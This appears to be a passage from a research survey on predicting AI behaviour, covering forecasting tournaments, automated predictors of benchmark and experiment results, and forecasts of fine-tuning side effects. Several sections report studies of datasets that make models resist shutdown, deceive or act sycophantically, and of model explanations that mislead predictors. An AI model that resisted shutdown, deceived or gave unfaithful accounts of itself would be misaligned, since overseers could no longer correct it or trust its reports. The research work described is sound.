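Superforecasters gave each of the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament a probability of 20.1% or less. A calibrated forecaster who gave those probabilities would see all four happen about once in 600 tries if the outcomes were unrelated, and about once in five if they always rose and fell together. The probabilities alone don't show whether superforecasters consistently tend to underestimate AI or misjudged its pace once.

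The relevant correlation is between the forecast errors, and it can be lower than the correlation between the scores. If forecasters get the general pace of progress right, their remaining errors come mostly from details of each test. That may have happened in 2025, when the median forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, too low for Cybench and OSWorld, and about right for the other two.

Accurate forecasts should also count for less than they seem to. Participants in the 2025 survey were close on several tests, but those forecasts may all reflect one correct judgment about the pace of progress that year.

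Forecasts from different years are better evidence, because the pace of AI progress can change between them. The tournament forecasts from 2022 were too low, the survey forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, and the panel's forecasts for 2026 already look too low. Different people made these forecasts, though, so they don't show one group improving and then getting worse.

Accuracy over a single year is also weak evidence of who will be right in the long run. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, there was almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the resolved questions and how likely they thought a global catastrophe was by 2100.

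## How much of the error better predictors remove

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended recent trends. If a rule or program beats people answering the same questions with the same information, part of their error was avoidable. Researchers now build automated predictors, statistical or AI models that forecast another AI system's behavior.

Suppose people average a log loss of 0.60 on a set of questions and an automated predictor averages 0.45. Then at least 0.15 of people's loss was avoidable. Computational irreducibility can't explain that part if the predictor used much less computation than running the system would. The remaining 0.45 could be due to randomness, or a better predictor might remove some of it.

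People and predictors rarely have the same information, because researchers often train a predictor on thousands of earlier outcomes that people haven't seen. Many studies also compare predictors only with simple rules, not with people. Those studies can show that a system is predictable, but not how badly people predict it.

### Which questions a model will answer correctly

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and someone moves it while she is away. A question about where she will look for it may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A 19th rating is for how hard the answer is to guess.

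For each of 15 language models, the researchers trained a predictor to estimate from these ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions and with a predictor that used averaged numerical codes for the words. The table shows how often each predictor gave a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing would score 50%.

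| Questions being predicted | 19 ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Averaged word codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| New tasks | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| New benchmarks | 75% | 69% | 48% |

All three predictors got worse as the questions became less familiar, as one would expect from distribution shift, but the ratings held up best.

The ratings also avoid a limitation of the ability model, which gives each task a single level of difficulty. One of the scales measures the amount of work separately, so the predictor can distinguish ten easy sums from one hard sum.

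People did much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The comparison isn't fair, though, because those experiments favored questions the models were unsure about, while the questions here range from very easy to very hard. Rating a question on 18 scales may also take as much computation as answering it. The result is good evidence that success on a task is predictable, but it doesn't show that predicting success takes less computation than doing the task.

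### The results of machine learning experiments

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared experts with an automated system on a related task, predicting the results of AI research. Given descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, they had to predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%). The system was right on 29 (64.4%).

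A difference of seven pairs out of 45 could fairly easily arise by chance. The system was also trained for the task, while the experts, who spent about nine minutes on each pair, were not. It combined a program that searched for relevant papers with a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results. Without that fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did little better than guessing, even with the same papers. So the comparison shows that the outcomes were partly predictable, but not that experts with the same examples would have done worse.

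When the worse idea was the more mathematically complex one, its complexity often misled the experts but not the system. On a larger set of 1,585 pairs, the system was right 77% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller fine-tuned models can match or beat leading models at this kind of comparison. This also suggests that learning from past outcomes matters more than general ability.

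Choosing the better of two ideas is easier than predicting how much an idea will help. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well five leading models could predict how 269 proposed changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes (*R*² = 0.49). The weakest model, Kimi K3, predicted the direction correctly 69% of the time, and its *R*² was 0.13.

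Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a score improved by two standard deviations, for example, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But a forecaster who can't tell which ideas will do exceptionally well should predict something moderate for all of them, and will therefore fall short on the ones that do. To check whether the predictions were too small overall, we need the average outcome for a given prediction. It follows from *R*² and the slope of the line that Bansal and colleagues fitted to predictions against outcomes:

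actual change per unit of predicted change = *R*² / slope = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

On average, the actual changes were about 20% smaller than Opus 5.5 predicted, and 28% to 38% smaller than the other four models predicted.

The study also tested how much more reasoning improves predictions, which nobody has properly tested with people forecasting AI. When the models had the same information but reasoned more, *R*² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, although chance could just barely explain the gain for Opus 5.5. This suggests that logical uncertainty caused some of their error. More reasoning made little difference to the two weakest models.

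Randomness probably doesn't explain most of Opus 5.5's errors. In a separate test, two models each wrote code for the same 66 ideas, and 58 of the ideas had nearly the same effect with either model's code.

### An estimate of the irreducible error

Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) measured this kind of randomness more directly in *TasteVal*, a benchmark that tests how well models and human experts design machine learning experiments. In one part, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing the earlier experiments from the same run and their scores. The researchers divided each prediction error by the average change between earlier scores in that run, so an error of 1 is as large as a typical change, and capped the result at 2.

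To estimate the irreducible error, the researchers ran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds. Even a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would have had an error of 0.211, because individual runs vary around that average.

| Predictor | Average error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the run's last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the run's best score so far | 0.561 |
| Leading models | About 0.41 |
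| Estimated irreducible error | 0.211 |

Jaffe and Sherburn report that models have closed half the gap between the first rule and the irreducible error, which implies an error of about 0.41, still nearly twice the irreducible error. Models have closed about 43% of the gap between the second rule, which is harder to beat, and the irreducible error.

The estimate of 0.211 is a lower bound because it leaves out the variation between a coding agent's attempts to carry out the same description. Models may therefore be closer to the limit than these figures suggest. Their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. If that trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap around October 2030.

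These predictions come from models, so they don't show how close a person would get. But some of the experts who designed experiments for the benchmark allowed for randomness. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

### Which side effects fine-tuning will have

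The survey about emergent misalignment recorded surprise instead of forecasts. For *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to make predictions. They had used an automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that change a model's behavior in ways unrelated to their apparent subject. One contains everyday questions and answers that have nothing to do with distress, but a model fine-tuned on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

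Researchers read examples from some of these datasets and chose which of eight behaviors each dataset would cause, such as resisting shutdown or speaking as if it were the 19th century. After excluding people who failed an attention check, the team had 168 predictions from 21 researchers, covering 64 datasets. The team then found that many datasets cause several of the behaviors, so it counted any of them as correct. The table shows the results under both this rule and the original one.

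| Predictor | Correct if it names the intended behavior | Correct if it names any behavior the dataset causes |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.5% | 50% |
| Always "resisting shutdown" | 12.5% | About 67% |
| Researchers | 21% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 86% |

Under the more lenient rule, someone who always answered "resisting shutdown" would have beaten the researchers, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave that answer for many of the datasets whose intended behavior it missed. The original rule gives a better comparison because it doesn't reward this habit. GPT-5.6 Sol was still right more than twice as often as the researchers.

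This is the clearest evidence that people's errors about fine-tuning are partly avoidable. The researchers could read all 150 examples in a dataset, and nobody had trained GPT-5.6 Sol specifically for the task. But the researchers spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and might have improved with more time or practice. The team had also chosen datasets that varied in how well GPT-5.6 models could predict them, so the 57% partly reflects that choice. The result is weak evidence for or against irreducibility, since fine-tuning such a small model on 150 examples may take less computation than having GPT-5.6 Sol read them.

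Predicting whether fine-tuning will have a substantial effect seems to be harder. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) introduced AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given kind of misbehavior, such as deception or sycophancy. Leading models that received only the question and examples of the data did poorly. Given one case where the misbehavior increased and one where it didn't, they assigned the first a higher probability between 48% and 65% of the time.

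Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into steps. An AI auditor searches the dataset for harmful patterns, and a second step rates how coherently the data encourages the misbehavior being predicted and how broadly it encourages misbehavior in general. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how common the misbehavior was after other fine-tuning runs and how often the model already showed it.

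This method ranked pairs correctly 80% of the time on datasets and models it had not seen before. Misbehavior increased in about 22% of the test cases, and always predicting 22% would have given a Brier score of 0.172. The method scored 0.134, which removed about a fifth of that error. GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four pieces of information and ranked cases almost as well, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that it scored 0.206, worse than always predicting 22%.

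The benchmark measures misbehavior with multiple-choice questions. When the team used its forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, models usually gave fewer bad answers to such questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

### Predicting side effects from a model's activations

Some methods use the model's internal activations instead of having another AI read the data. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) averages a model's activations over the training examples and adds a multiple of that average to its activations as it answers test questions. This imitates some of the effect of fine-tuning without changing the model's weights, and takes about a fifth of fine-tuning's computing time or a little more. The paper tests the method on datasets meant to give Qwen3-14B a preference for something their text never mentions.

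| Target of the preference | Before fine-tuning | Predicted after fine-tuning | Actual after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method came close for pandas and the UK, but greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York. Its average error was 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46 for assuming no change. The team tried several multiples and reported the best result, so a forecast with the multiple fixed in advance might do worse.

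Activations still seem to contain information that a written description misses. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how this affected their support for others. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted the effect (rank correlation 0.05). Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the values predicted it better (0.45), though the highest correlation such a method could reach was about 0.89. This fits what Li and colleagues found for emergent misalignment.

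### When advances will happen

Automated predictors have so far done little better than simple rules at forecasting when scientific advances will happen. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on published advances in eight fields. No model was right more than 53% of the time about whether a particular advance would occur by a given date, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

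All six models also predicted dates that were too late on average, by about 5 to 36 months. This resembles people's underestimates of AI test scores, but it could also result from the choice of date questions, which covered only advances that had happened by March 2026. A model whose training data ended in August 2025 could therefore guess at most about seven months too early, but it could guess years too late.

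### Whether explanations help people predict a model

A forecaster who can't use an automated predictor might still ask the model for an explanation. A good test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in a slightly different case, a property called counterfactual simulatability.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an explanation that fails this test. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would expect it to go straight again when the men and women changed places, but it swerved.

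An explanation can pass the test even if the model's behavior is bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb". That is a poor rule, but knowing it would let anyone predict the refusals.

Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help by comparing predictions made with and without them:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

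Gain here means the share of prediction errors removed, so an increase in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 33%. The study tested 18 models on moral dilemmas and on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. The formula treats every error as avoidable, so if some of the models' answers were random, the explanations removed a larger share of the avoidable errors than these figures show. But about 5% to 15% of explanations led all the predictors to the wrong answer.

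Those predictors were AI models. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a question such as "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and predicted its answer to a variation, such as one about a sports car. They predicted better with explanations, but the explanations came in the second phase, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Among AI predictors, explanations helped a weaker model about twice as much as a stronger one, which already predicted better without them.

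*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behavior and mistakes in open-ended conversations, where forecasters probably need the most help. In these cases, models' ordinary explanations didn't help any of the five AI predictors. Training the models to give better explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. People also tend to believe long, confident explanations, so they might be misled too.

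### Whether models can predict themselves

A model might predict its own behavior better than outsiders can if it has information about itself that they lack. Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024, as described in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They fine-tuned one model to predict properties of its own answers and another to predict the first model's answers. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

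*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses another explanation. Models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. Other researchers found no further advantage from self-prediction after accounting for this similarity. A forecaster can use an accurate self-prediction whatever the reason for it, but if the reason is similarity, a closely related model might predict the model's behavior nearly as well.

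*Can LLMs Introspect?* also describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different considerations. The weights the models reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights they used, while models without this training did little better than chance. But the training may have taught the models a fact about themselves that they could repeat without observing how they make decisions.

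Self-prediction has done less well in broader tests. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found no sign that more capable models are better at describing how they behave across different situations. In AlignmentForecastBench, models predicting the effects of their own fine-tuning ranked pairs correctly 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. That may be weak evidence about self-knowledge, because most other models also did poorly on these questions.

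However, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. For now, people can use a model's account of itself as one piece of evidence, but they should check it against samples of its behavior.

### Causes of the main mispredictions

The table gives the best-supported cause of each misprediction, although the evidence for several is thin. Most of the missing tests would randomly give some forecasters something that others don't get, such as samples, time or feedback. Tests could also give them knowledge of a network's internal workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as being able to use such knowledge to predict its behavior. For example, readers of the maze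 predictions could receive a description of the network's components before they forecast.

| Misprediction | Best-supported cause | Test that researchers ran | Missing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players gave GPT-4's results extreme probabilities that were often wrong | Overconfidence, for unknown reasons | Compare with always saying 50% | Record players' reasons and show some of them sample answers |
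| People expected ChatGPT to fail the mathematics problems that people find hard | Projection of human difficulty | Describe an AI as a black box in a related task | Repeat with current models, with and without samples |
| People expected GPT-4o to choose much as people do | Projection, and too little knowledge of the model | Ask for the same predictions about other people | Show some participants the model's other choices |
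| People trusted wrong answers that came with confident explanations | Reliance on wording and length | Vary both | Tell some participants that a person wrote the explanations |
| Some readers mispredicted where the mouse would go | Distribution shift | Move the cheese | Show some readers recordings from new mazes |
| Researchers didn't expect insecure code to cause broad misalignment | Forecaster shift, perhaps with logical uncertainty | Survey their surprise | Collect probabilities and vary thinking time and examples |
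| Researchers mispredicted the side effects of ordinary-looking data | Probably forecaster shift | Compare with GPT-5.6 Sol | Give feedback on practice datasets first |
| Experts often chose the worse of two research ideas | Unclear, though complexity misled some | Compare with a fine-tuned system | Let experts study the same past results |
| People miscalculated the output of a small network | Logical uncertainty, or not understanding the task | Compare models that need more or fewer operations | Assign thinking time at random and pay for accuracy |
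| Forecasters underestimated AI test scores | Misjudged growth | Compare with results and simple trends | Give some forecasters data on past trends and spending |
| Developers expected AI to save them time | Tests that cover only part of the job | Randomly allow or forbid AI | Repeat with current tools and show developers their earlier times |
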